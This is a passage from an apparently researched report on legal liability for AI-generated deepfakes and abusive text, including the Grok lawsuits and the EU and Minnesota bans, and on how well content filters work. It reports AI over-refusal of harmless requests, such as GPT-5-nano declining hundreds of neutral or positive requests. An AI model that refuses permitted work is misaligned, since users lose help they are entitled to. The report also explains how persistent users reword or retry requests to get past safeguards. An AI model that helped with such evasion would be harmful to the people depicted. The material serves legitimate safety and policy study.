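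Asato claims misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. For the first claim, she must show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy and that it outweighs the other side's freedom of expression. Data protection law regulates how organisations handle information about identifiable people. She wants damages and a formal acknowledgement that what happened to her was unlawful. In July she also asked for an order requiring xAI to adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" against manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

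xAI denies liability in a written defence dated 29 October. According to Claims Journal, its lawyers say that it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. They argue that reasonable people would understand the remaining images to be "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato could not expect privacy in them. On data protection, part of their answer is that the company "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

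Two English decisions give Asato some support for a privacy claim. The Court of Appeal held in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) that information can be private whether or not it is true, and the Supreme Court held in *PJS v News Group Newspapers* (2016) that privacy law protects people from intrusion as well as from the disclosure of secrets. Asato complained of intrusion when she told reporters that it was as if somebody had "digitally stripped" her. But those cases concerned real private lives, and a court might decide that a picture everyone knows to be invented reveals nothing about her. On that reasoning, a company would be safer the more outlandish its fakes were.

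xAI's point about prompts seems weaker. Data protection law places most duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides the purposes and means of using the information. A user decides that he wants a picture of Asato in a bikini. xAI decided how Grok would find her face, alter it and publish the result, and more than one party can be a controller. In a statement that Claims Journal quoted, Asato said the company admits to gathering pictures from the web and to posting what Grok made through its own account.

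The order she wants would protect only her, and a judge would have to define "effective" for a system whose output varies between attempts. xAI says she is not entitled to the order.

### Defective products and careless design

In January 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued xAI in a federal court in San José on behalf of herself and others in her position. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) calls Grok a chatbot that "humiliates and sexually exploits women and girls". It alleges that xAI knew of the danger and failed to put safeguards in place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

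Suits of this kind can rest on negligence or product liability. To prove negligence, claimants must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused harm that the law compensates. These steps closely follow the moral case against the developer, and a judge may use something like Learned Hand's formula to decide whether the developer breached its duty. Under product liability, claimants need not prove carelessness. In California they can win by showing that a design's risks outweigh its benefits, and evidence of a safer design helps. The rival chatbots that refused Reuters' requests would be obvious examples of such a design.

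The developer has two good defences. One is that software that answers questions is a service or a form of speech, not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a case on this ground. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself was suing the makers of Character.AI, and the judge let her pursue claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

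The other defence is that the harm is not of a kind the law compensates. American courts award damages for physical injury much more readily than for distress alone, and a fake picture causes no physical injury. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product from 9 December 2026 and covers medically recognised psychological harm. But an invasion of privacy or an act of discrimination is not enough by itself, so a woman might have a claim under the directive if a fake picture made her ill, but not if it only humiliated her.

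In the Grok cases, the parties have argued mostly about where the cases should be heard. xAI's terms send disputes to Texas. Four plaintiffs in the San José case want to keep it in California and their names secret, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. On 28 September the judge refused to pause or move the case, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. In July, Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reported that a judge had declined to delay the transfer to Texas of a suit that a woman filed in New York over nude pictures.

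In another proposed class action, the claimant makes the more serious allegation that xAI used Grok's abusive images to train it to make more, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If she proved this, xAI could not blame the user who typed the request, because users do not choose the training data.

### Misleading promises to consumers

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X Corp. and two xAI companies over Grok on 23 November 2026. Both states rely on consumer protection law, which forbids businesses from misleading their customers, so they do not have to prove that anyone's privacy was harmed or that a chatbot is a product.

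According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards, exaggerated how well they enforced them and intentionally concealed the risks. The Virginia Attorney General's Office (2026) says it is acting for the millions of Virginians with X accounts and accuses the company of misleading them with "false reassurances" that their images would be safe. Oregon makes similar allegations and also claims that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice.

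Oregon's extra claim matters because a case about broken promises requires the company to have made promises. A company that openly sold a tool for undressing people, and warned everybody what it did, would have misled nobody. Oregon's claim could still reach that company, since it concerns what the defendants sold as well as how they described it. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026) summarised the two states' case as an accusation that the businesses avoided safeguards when designing and launching the chatbot.

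Virginia law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon law up to $25,000. If a court found 10,000 violations, the maximum would be $25 million in Virginia and $250 million in Oregon, so the total depends heavily on how the courts count violations. Oregon wants to count every misleading statement, omission and unconscionable tactic separately. Virginia is also asking for restitution for consumers, but a woman whose picture somebody altered may not count as a consumer if she never used X.

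X's safety team replied that X and Grok prohibit such images, that users deliberately bypassed the safeguards and that the company has since tightened them. This is a stronger defence against some of the allegations than others. If the companies told the public that their safeguards worked, evidence that many users easily bypassed them would support the states' case.

Baltimore had brought a comparable suit in March. GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law* reported the city's claim that xAI promoted Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people. In its *Complaint* (2026), the city asks for civil penalties and an order against the companies.

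### Minnesota's ban and the First Amendment

From 1 August 2026, a Minnesota law barred website operators, software developers and others from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that were not shown in the original photograph. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported that only one state legislator opposed the law and that victims can sue for damages. State officials can seek up to $500,000 per violation.

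xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the free speech guarantee in the First Amendment. Some of its objections are fairly strong. According to Fortune, the company complains that the law makes no allowance for developers who try in good faith to prevent such images, and that it covers pictures to which the person shown has agreed, or which that person has made. It also objects that "intimate part" includes parts of the body that people routinely show in public.

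Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September to suspend the law while the case continued. He acknowledged that the constitutional issues "are complex" (MPR News, 2026) but did not decide them. He ruled that xAI had not shown the immediate and irreparable harm required (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). By then the company had already changed Grok in Minnesota (Ticong, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, 2026). This suggests that the threat of a large enough penalty can get a developer to act before any court imposes one.

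On 2 October a federal appeals court suspended the law until it has heard xAI's appeal (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit*, 2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it gives little indication of how the court will rule.

### The EU's prohibition

European legislators addressed two of xAI's objections to the Minnesota law by allowing for consent and reasonable precautions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. One covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and the other covers sexual material involving children. The prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026 (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). Members of the European Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174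 abstentions.

The AI Act divides duties between "providers", who are roughly the developers, and "deployers", who use a system under their own authority. A provider breaks the new rules if it offers a system intended to make such material. It also breaks them if three things are true of a system with another purpose:

- The system's design makes such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
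- Users can get the output without significant technical modification.
- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people report.

Recital 12, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. It lists measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. A deployer breaks the rules only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so accidental output is not a violation.

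Most people who misuse a chatbot are not deployers under the AI Act, because Article 3(4) excludes anyone using a system in a personal, non-professional activity. The new regulation did not change that definition. Recital 12 cannot widen it either, although its mention of deployers who circumvent safeguards might seem to cover ordinary malicious users. A prosecutor might argue that publishing a fake publicly is no longer a personal activity, as the EU's highest court has held in data protection cases, but the exclusion would still be a serious obstacle.

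Suppose Joan and Colin's garden centre is in Ireland, and its rented chatbot can edit photographs to show customers how a shrub would look in their garden. Colin uploads Joan's picture from the staff page, asks for a nude and gets a realistic one. Joan is identifiable and has not consented, so the prohibition covers this kind of picture.

The developer did not build the tool to make nudes, so its liability depends on the three conditions. By now, any maker of a photo editor should expect requests for them. The developer has broken the law if it had no check in place and a tester could get the same result by typing the same sentence, but not if Colin first had to rebuild the software. If he spent an afternoon rewording his request, liability depends on how good the safeguards were and whether the developer fixed the weakness once Joan had reported it.

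The garden centre is a deployer, but it wanted the chatbot to make pictures of shrubs, so it has not broken the prohibition, even if it carelessly chose a tool with poor safeguards. If it had commissioned the chatbot and offered it under its own name, it might count as a provider too. Colin wanted what the law forbids, but the prohibition does not apply to him because he was acting as a customer and not in the course of a profession. It would apply if he ran a business selling such pictures.

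Joan would have to pursue Colin under Irish law, which the AI Act does not change. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices, but none of that money would go to her.

If Colin had asked for a picture of Joan in a bikini, nobody would have broken the prohibition, because Recital 12 excludes realistic pictures that keep the intimate parts covered and show no sexually explicit activity. Many of the pictures women complained about in January 2026 were of this kind.

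| Law | Whom it reaches | Realistic nude of an adult | Bikini picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Whoever publishes it, and platforms that fail to remove it | Covered once someone publishes it | Not covered |
| British creation offence | Whoever makes or requests it | Covered | Doubtful |
| Minnesota's law (suspended) | Companies that let users make it | Covered | Possibly, if xAI reads "intimate part" correctly |
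| EU prohibition | Providers and professional deployers | Covered, subject to the tests for safeguards and purpose | Not covered |

### The Digital Services Act and other regulators

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok on X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission can therefore find X at fault for failing to look for those risks, without proving who made any particular picture.

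Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of the three annual risk reports X has published mentions Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. Citing internal documents, she adds that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

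The omission could also affect the new prohibition. Under recital 32 of the new regulation, when an AI system is embedded in a very large platform, the authorities are to begin with the platform's own risk assessment under the DSA. If X leaves Grok out again, they will have to begin without X's assessment of Grok's risks.

The European Commission's investigation of Grok was still open on 3 December 2026. That day, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced provisional findings about scam advertisements in a case the Commission had opened in April 2024. Meta may now reply before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. If the Grok case took as long, provisional findings would not arrive until the autumn of 2028, though the Commission may well treat images of children as more urgent.

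Other authorities have moved faster. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January 2026, and both restored access within weeks after the company promised better safeguards. A block is crude because it cuts off every user in the country, but a regulator can impose one without deciding who is to blame. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, also opened an investigation into X that January. According to The Next Web, prosecutors in Paris are conducting a criminal investigation, and Musk has declined to cooperate.

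### Racist and sexist text

The law covers abusive text much less than abusive images. The EU's prohibition covers images, video, audio and "similar material", and the American and British offences cover pictures. Someone insulted by a chatbot's words has to rely on older laws written with human speakers in mind.

A named person can sue for defamation if a chatbot's output contains a false factual claim that damages their reputation. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false claim for a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. In Germany, the Hamburg Regional Court took a stricter view that September. It issued an interim order against xAI over a false claim by its chatbot, Grok, that the campaign group Campact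 was funded with public money. The court attributed the claim to xAI because Grok's account had published it.

Defamation law does not fit most abuse, because most abuse makes no factual claim. Nobody could mistake Grok's stories about raping Will Stancil for reports of real events. Some countries, including Switzerland, punish insults even when they make no factual claim, which is why Karin Keller-Sutter could file a criminal complaint there over Grok's vulgar "roast". These laws can also protect powerful people from criticism. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered Grok posts blocked for insulting President Erdoğan and others.

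Abuse of a whole group is even harder to bring to court. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most racist and sexist speech, and a member of a large group cannot sue over an insult to the whole group. European countries are stricter about race and religion. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and in November 2025 Paris prosecutors added Grok's remarks about the gas chambers at Auschwitz to their investigation of X. But hate speech offences generally require intent. A user who asks for propaganda and spreads it may have that intent, but a developer whose chatbot produces it unprompted probably does not.

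The law gives the least protection against sexist text. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish public incitement to hatred on grounds such as race and religion, but not sex. A 2024 directive adds online incitement on grounds of gender, and member states have until June 2027 to implement it. In England, the offences of stirring up hatred cover race, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex. South Korea penalised Scatter Lab for misusing private messages, not for the output of its chatbot, Luda.

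Discrimination law might help users whom a chatbot abuses. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a business that serves the public must not harass its customers on grounds that include race and sex. The customer need not prove intent if the conduct had the effect of violating her dignity, but she would have to persuade a court that the chatbot's reply was the business's own conduct. A Canadian tribunal accepted a similar argument in 2024, when it made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistaken advice about fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own advice.

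However, the Equality Act does not forbid businesses from harassing customers over their religion or sexual orientation. If a shop's chatbot insulted a woman for being a woman, she might have a claim against the shop, but the student whose religion a chatbot mocked would not have one on that ground.

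## What content filtering can and cannot prevent

The EU's new prohibition exempts a developer whose safeguards are adequate. Under Learned Hand's formula, a developer is not negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden exceeds the expected harm it would prevent. To apply either test, we have to know how much abuse a safeguard stops and how many harmless conversations it interrupts.

### The layers of safeguards

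Developers usually combine several safeguards, which work at different times and use different information. The table shows how each applies to Colin's request for a plant label that makes Joan, the garden centre's cashier, sound old and ugly.

| Layer | What it works on | What it could do about Colin |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | The text and images collected for training | The developer removes contemptuous writing long before Colin types anything |
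| Refusal training | The system prompt and the conversation so far | The model declines, because it has learned not to mock named people |
| System prompt | The operator's guesses about what customers will ask | The garden centre tells the chatbot to discuss only plants |
| Request filter | The user's message, sometimes with earlier ones | A separate program blocks the request before the model receives it |
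| Reply filter | The finished reply | A separate program blocks the label before Colin receives it |
| Limits on features | Kinds of use, not single messages | The developer offers shops a chatbot that only looks up plant care |
| Monitoring of accounts | A user's record over days or weeks | The developer notices that Colin has asked for 40 such labels |

Data cleaning is unlikely to stop Colin, because a model can insult a cashier without any insults about cashiers in its training data. It can combine the style of a plant label with unkind words about age, which appear in many good novels. A reply filter matters most for the student who asks for help with an essay and has her religion mocked, because her request contains nothing for a request filter to catch. Limits on features are crude but dependable, since a chatbot with no tool for editing photographs cannot edit one, however the user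 words the request.

The preamble to the European Union's rules on intimate images lists versions of all seven layers. It adds "notice and action", which lets people report output so that the company can deal with it. This is the only measure on the list that Joan could take part in, and only after the label existed.

Several filters together stop more abusive messages than one does, but fewer than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. If two filters each miss 5% of abusive messages and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25% get past both. In practice, a subtly abusive remark that one filter misses is likely to get past the other too, especially if their developers trained them on similar examples.

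### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and refusals

The simplest filter is a keyword list like Luda's. It is inexpensive, fast and easy to explain to a user who complains. But because it ignores meaning, it might block a dog breeder who asks what to feed a pregnant bitch and let through Colin's request, which contains no swear words.

A classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. It scores each new message, and the filter acts on scores above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also more harmless messages. Many recent filters are guard models, which are language models trained to judge messages against a safety policy.

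A chatbot's filter is separate from its model, though people often say the filter blocked a request when the model itself refused. The developer can replace the filter without changing the model, but usually has to train the model further to change what it refuses. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filter out.

### Recall, false positives and precision

Three figures describe a filter's performance. Recall is the share of abusive messages that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are abusive.

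Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million messages a day, of which 10,000 are abusive. With a recall of 95%, its filter catches 9,500 of the abusive messages and misses 500. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also wrongly flags 99,900 of the 9,990,000 harmless messages. Of the 109,400 messages it flags, only 9,500, or about 9%, are abusive.

| Daily figures | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate |
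|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages caught | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Abusive messages missed | 500 | 500 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| Precision | about 9% | about 49% |

Precision is low because harmless messages outnumber abusive ones by 999 to 1, so even a small false positive rate produces many wrong flags. Cutting that rate to a tenth raises precision considerably, but half of the flags are still wrong.

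The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the company does with it. If the chatbot only changes the subject, a wrong flag is a small nuisance. If the company suspends accounts automatically, it will punish tens of thousands of innocent people a day. Having staff check each flag would be fairer, but at ten seconds per flag, checking the first filter's flags would take 38 people working eight-hour shifts every day, and checking the second's would take about seven.

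Precision also depends on how common abuse is. If a million of the 10 million messages were abusive, the first filter would flag 950,000 abusive messages and 90,000 harmless ones, so 91% of its flags would be right. A filter's precision in a test where half the messages are abusive is therefore a poor guide to its precision on a chatbot that receives one abusive message in a thousand.

Published results need the same caution. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters on about 7,800 chatbot-written texts, nearly half of them hateful. OpenAI's newer moderation filter had a recall of 85% and a precision of 82%, which implies a false positive rate of about 16%. If one message in a thousand were abusive, only about one flag in 190 would be correct at those error rates. That estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary use, because the harmless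 texts in this collection were about races, religions and other groups that people often insult, which makes them harder to recognise as harmless than questions about train times.

### Early experiments with filters

Researchers at Facebook published two experiments that showed how far a chatbot filter could improve and what drawbacks the improvement had. In the first, reported in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues began with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked paid workers to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would pass as safe. The researchers then retrained the classifier on 1,000 of the successful messages and repeated the exercise.

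Workers scored an average of 4.56 points against the original classifier, 2.56 after one round of retraining and 1.6 after two. When the researchers instead showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply, the average rose to 2.89, even though the classifier had been retrained a third time. After someone mentioned a love of reading, one worker replied, "reading the menu doesnt count". That is recognizable as an insult only with the earlier message, and this classifier judged each message separately.

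Retraining also led the classifier to flag more messages, both abusive and harmless. On the original Wikipedia comments, its recall rose from 82% to 86% while its precision fell from 85% to 71%. That trade-off may be worthwhile on a site full of trolls but not in a homework helper.

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of BlenderBot with different safety layers, using 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. Three people judged each reply. Without a filter, 55% of the replies were acceptable. Adding a classifier that checked both the user's messages and the chatbot's, and changed the subject when it found a problem, raised this to 87.2%. Retraining the classifier on thousands of conversations in which workers had goaded chatbots raised the figure to 94.4%, which still left about one reply in 18 unacceptable. People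 found the filtered versions about as engaging as the original.

Preventing the chatbot from generating words on a keyword list only slightly reduced its offensive replies to Reddit posts. An automatic classifier marked 10% of replies as offensive with no list, 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another, as the chatbot could be just as unpleasant in ordinary words.

Their results on data cleaning were less predictable. Removing every author whose posts were often offensive left only 30% of the training data. Removing individual offensive exchanges left 70% and produced the safer model. Evidently, many people who are usually polite sometimes write something nasty, and these posts remain if the developer removes only the worst authors.

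Xu and colleagues also tried building the safeguard into the model by replacing offensive exchanges in its training data with examples of changing the subject. One version changed the subject in 97.2% of its replies to Reddit posts, which made it very safe but tedious to talk to for long.

### What happens when a user keeps trying

A user who keeps trying can get past a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 in a row fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

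Real attempts are not independent. If a filter always treats the same message the same way, resending a blocked message achieves nothing, so the true figure could be much lower than 63%. But people also learn from failure, so the figure could be higher for a patient user. Xu and colleagues found that the odds of an offensive reply rose by about 15% with each further message in a conversation, as workers discovered what their chatbot would respond to. Workers also did better the more conversations they had completed.

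This is the best argument for monitoring accounts as well as messages. If the developer stops a user after ten failed attempts, the chance of a success falls from 63% to about 10%. A filter ten times as good, which let through only 0.1% of attempts, would achieve almost exactly the same over 100 attempts. Counting refusals is probably much easier than building that filter, though it only works if the user can't simply open another account. (Whether the threat of suspension also discourages people from trying is a question about users, not filters.)

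### Recent tests of moderation filters

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including guard models and general-purpose models asked to act as filters. None of the researchers works for a company that sells filters. The study tested request filters on 1,100 harmful requests in 11 categories, including hate speech, and 300 harmless ones.

The best request filter, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Several others caught about 93% with false positive rates below 2%. The best reply filters caught between 94% and 96%. Qwen3Guard took about a fifth of a second per request and cost 13 cents per 1,000, or much less if the company processed requests in batches. Checking all 10 million messages in the earlier example would cost about $1,300 a day, which a large developer could afford.

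The accuracy figures need careful reading because Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline requests and did not include hate speech in their test of reply filters. The sample was also small. A filter that flagged none of the 300 harmless requests could still have a false positive rate of up to about 1%. The test cannot distinguish that rate from 0.1%, although in the worked example 1% produced 99,900 wrong flags a day and 0.1% produced 9,990.

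Hard cases produce very different results. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five systems in 11 languages on implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, swearing or open insults, and on harmless text that resembles hate, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The table gives the error rates in English, Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters.

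| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed | Hindi: harmless flagged | Hindi: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% | 57.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard (small) | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% | 22.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (large) | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 19.9% | 77.1% |
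| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The larger Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the harmless English statements, although it had flagged none of the harmless requests in *BELLS-O*, which used a stricter setting. PolyGuard missed almost no English hate, but it also flagged most of the harmless text. The keyword list did worse than chance in English and caught nothing in Arabic.

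Larger models helped speakers of some languages more than others. Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system ranked hateful statements above similar but harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In nine of the languages, the average score rose from 0.65 with the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on the same statements, so the low scores are mostly due to weaknesses in the filters.

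Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds a different kind of safety system, so they have some incentive to find that existing filters perform poorly. They also used guard models to judge statements, although developers build these models to judge requests to a chatbot. Still, they used public test statements and openly available models, and an independent audit had already found similar mistakes in commercial services.

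That audit, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), sent five million queries to the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and to Perspective, which belongs to a Google subsidiary. Amazon's service did well on long comments with explicit hate, missing 8.1% of the hateful comments and wrongly flagging 7.5% of the harmless ones. On a collection of mostly implicit hate, it missed 51.9%, and Perspective missed 75.4%. Google's own service tended to flag harmless text. In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it marked 385 as toxic. The tests were run in 2024 and the companies may have improved their services since, but the better results on explicit hate fit the later findings.

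### Refusals, and refusals of harmless requests

Some models now refuse hateful requests very reliably. Becker and colleagues asked nine models for negative, neutral and positive statements about 34 groups, and in two-thirds of the attempts they also tried to override the model's refusals. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and the openly released GPT-OSS, produced no hateful text in 1,836 attempts each. Mistral 7B, a small open model, produced hateful text 1,253 times. GPT-4 produced 312 hateful texts in an earlier study with the same method, so OpenAI had apparently fixed what allowed them.

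Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, did most of the labelling, and it disagreed with human judges on about 12% of a sample. But it made no mistakes on the GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS texts in that sample, so the zeros for those two models are probably close to correct. They apply only to these prompts, and a more inventive user might have succeeded with others.

This reliability came with too many refusals. GPT-5-nano declined 1,521 of the 1,836 requests, although only 918 asked for something negative, so at least 603 of its refusals were to neutral or positive requests. Many of these probably included text meant to defeat its safeguards, which is a good reason for suspicion, but it still refused some requests for something positive about a religion.

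Researchers use the term over-refusal for a model refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. A model may refuse because the request resembles one about killing a snake. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more of the harmless ones that look similar.

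Two standard tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, measure how often models refuse harmless requests. XSTest has 250 handwritten requests and OR-Bench has 80,000, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six recent models came close to the best possible results on the classic tests of this kind. This is real progress, though developers have had years to train on public examples.

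Progress on over-refusal has also been uneven. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models given personas from different social groups. Newer versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen refused harmless tasks less often than older ones, but Google's Gemma 2 refused more often than the first Gemma. The medium-sized Gemma 2 wrongly refused 13.2% of the time in a task about offensiveness. The choice of model affected refusals more than model size did, which suggests that over-refusal depends largely on how each developer trains its models.

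### Mistakes about dialect

Filters are more likely to flag harmless messages from people who speak a minority dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 labelled tweets. It marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white Americans. A classifier trained on a different collection made a similar mistake for 26.0% and 4.5% of tweets, respectively.

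Part of the cause was how people labelled the examples. The researchers asked workers to rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them which dialect each tweet was probably in. Workers without this information said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1% for workers who had it. A classifier trained on labels from the uninformed workers will copy their misunderstandings. It will also appear more accurate than it is, because the researchers have to check it against the same kind of labels.

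The problem persists in later classifiers. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a widely used open classifier gave text in African American English toxicity scores that were, on average, 1.8 times as high as those for text in standard American English. The filters that developers use to clean training data also remove a disproportionate amount of African American language, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). Filtering meant to prevent racist output can therefore leave a model with fewer examples of the way many Black Americans write.

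Image generators have the same problem. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had an AI model rewrite 2,400 harmless picture descriptions in five dialects. One open filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the standard versions, 32.4% of those in African American English and 43.8% of those in Chicano English, which many Mexican Americans speak. It flagged no more in Indian English than in standard English, and fewer in Jamaican English. OpenAI's filter hardly ever flagged a harmless description, but it caught slightly fewer harmful ones in some dialects than in standard English.

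An AI model's imitation of a dialect may exaggerate its features, so these percentages might be too high for real speakers. Unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain the difference, because adding random typing errors to the standard versions did not have the same effect. Kim and colleagues removed most of the difference by retraining the filter on equal amounts of text in each dialect. The developer could have done this before release, but would first have needed to collect enough examples.

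### Victims and researchers

A keyword list cannot distinguish abuse from a quotation of it. If a woman pastes a man's threats into a chatbot and asks for help reporting him, the list would treat her message like his. Even a good classifier would have to recognise that she is quoting him to avoid the same mistake. A refusal could make her feel that she had done something wrong.

These studies did not test victims' own requests, but some tested counter-speech, which also repeats abuse in order to oppose it. Sabadin and colleagues found that the small Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of counter-speech, and Hartmann and colleagues found that all five commercial services flagged too much of it. The services also flagged too many reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves without contempt. A gay man who describes himself with one of these words may have his message blocked as an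 attack on gay people.

A filter can wrongly flag a text because it contains a harmless word for a group. At the threshold Becker and colleagues chose, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 others, including one written as if by someone who was glad to be gay. The problem disappeared when the researchers applied the earlier study's threshold to that study's texts, so developers may be able to avoid some of these errors by choosing the threshold more carefully and checking the results for each group.

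Telling a chatbot why one needs the material can make it more likely to refuse. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, small models that an organisation can run on its own computers refused more harmless requests when the prompt mentioned a legal setting. Computer security researchers had found a similar effect when users said they had permission. Developers would not want to teach users to withhold context, but a lawyer preparing a harassment case might do better by saying less about it.

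Filtering can also hinder researchers who study abuse, because they need chatbots to read it, classify it and sometimes produce it. A model that refuses to label a racist remark cannot help them measure racism. Testing whether image generators will produce sexual images of children is harder still, because making such images is normally a crime. The European Union says its prohibition should not prevent legitimate safety testing, but only where national law provides a defence for it.

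### What a message or picture leaves out

Better classifiers will reduce many of these errors, but some abuse depends on facts that the filter does not have. If a colleague asks for a picture of a woman in a bikini, the result is humiliating for her, even though it can be identical to a holiday snap she requested herself. A filter can estimate how much skin the picture shows and may recognise a famous face, but it cannot determine from the picture whether she agreed to it.

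A system that examined whole conversations and account histories might detect that a user had requested similar pictures of six different women. But it would also analyze a great deal of innocent private conversation, as Sabadin and colleagues point out, and people tell chatbots things they would not want a company's safety team to read.

The European Union expects apps designed to make intimate images to have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person shown. Most general chatbots are not designed for this. Without such a check, they can refuse every request to undress a real person, including requests from the few users who want pictures of themselves, or they can trust users who say they have consent, which does not protect a woman whose colleague lies about having hers.

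## Teaching, warning and sanctioning users

If a man tells a chatbot that his colleague has agreed to a picture when she hasn't, no content filter can detect the lie. The filter wouldn't need to detect it if somebody could persuade him not to ask. Education tries to do this by teaching people, for instance, how a fake picture affects the woman in it. A warning interrupts them when they are deciding whether to make the request. A sanction, such as suspending an account, gives them more to lose if they make an abusive one.

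### Why users ask for abuse

Some users don't know the rules or don't realize the harm. A man may believe that nobody could mind a nude picture that everyone knows is fake, or assume that a chatbot would refuse anything illegal. Other users are curious or joking. They may know that the picture would upset the woman it shows, but they aren't thinking about her when they type the request. Others want to hurt somebody, as Colin did when he had the garden centre's chatbot describe Joan.

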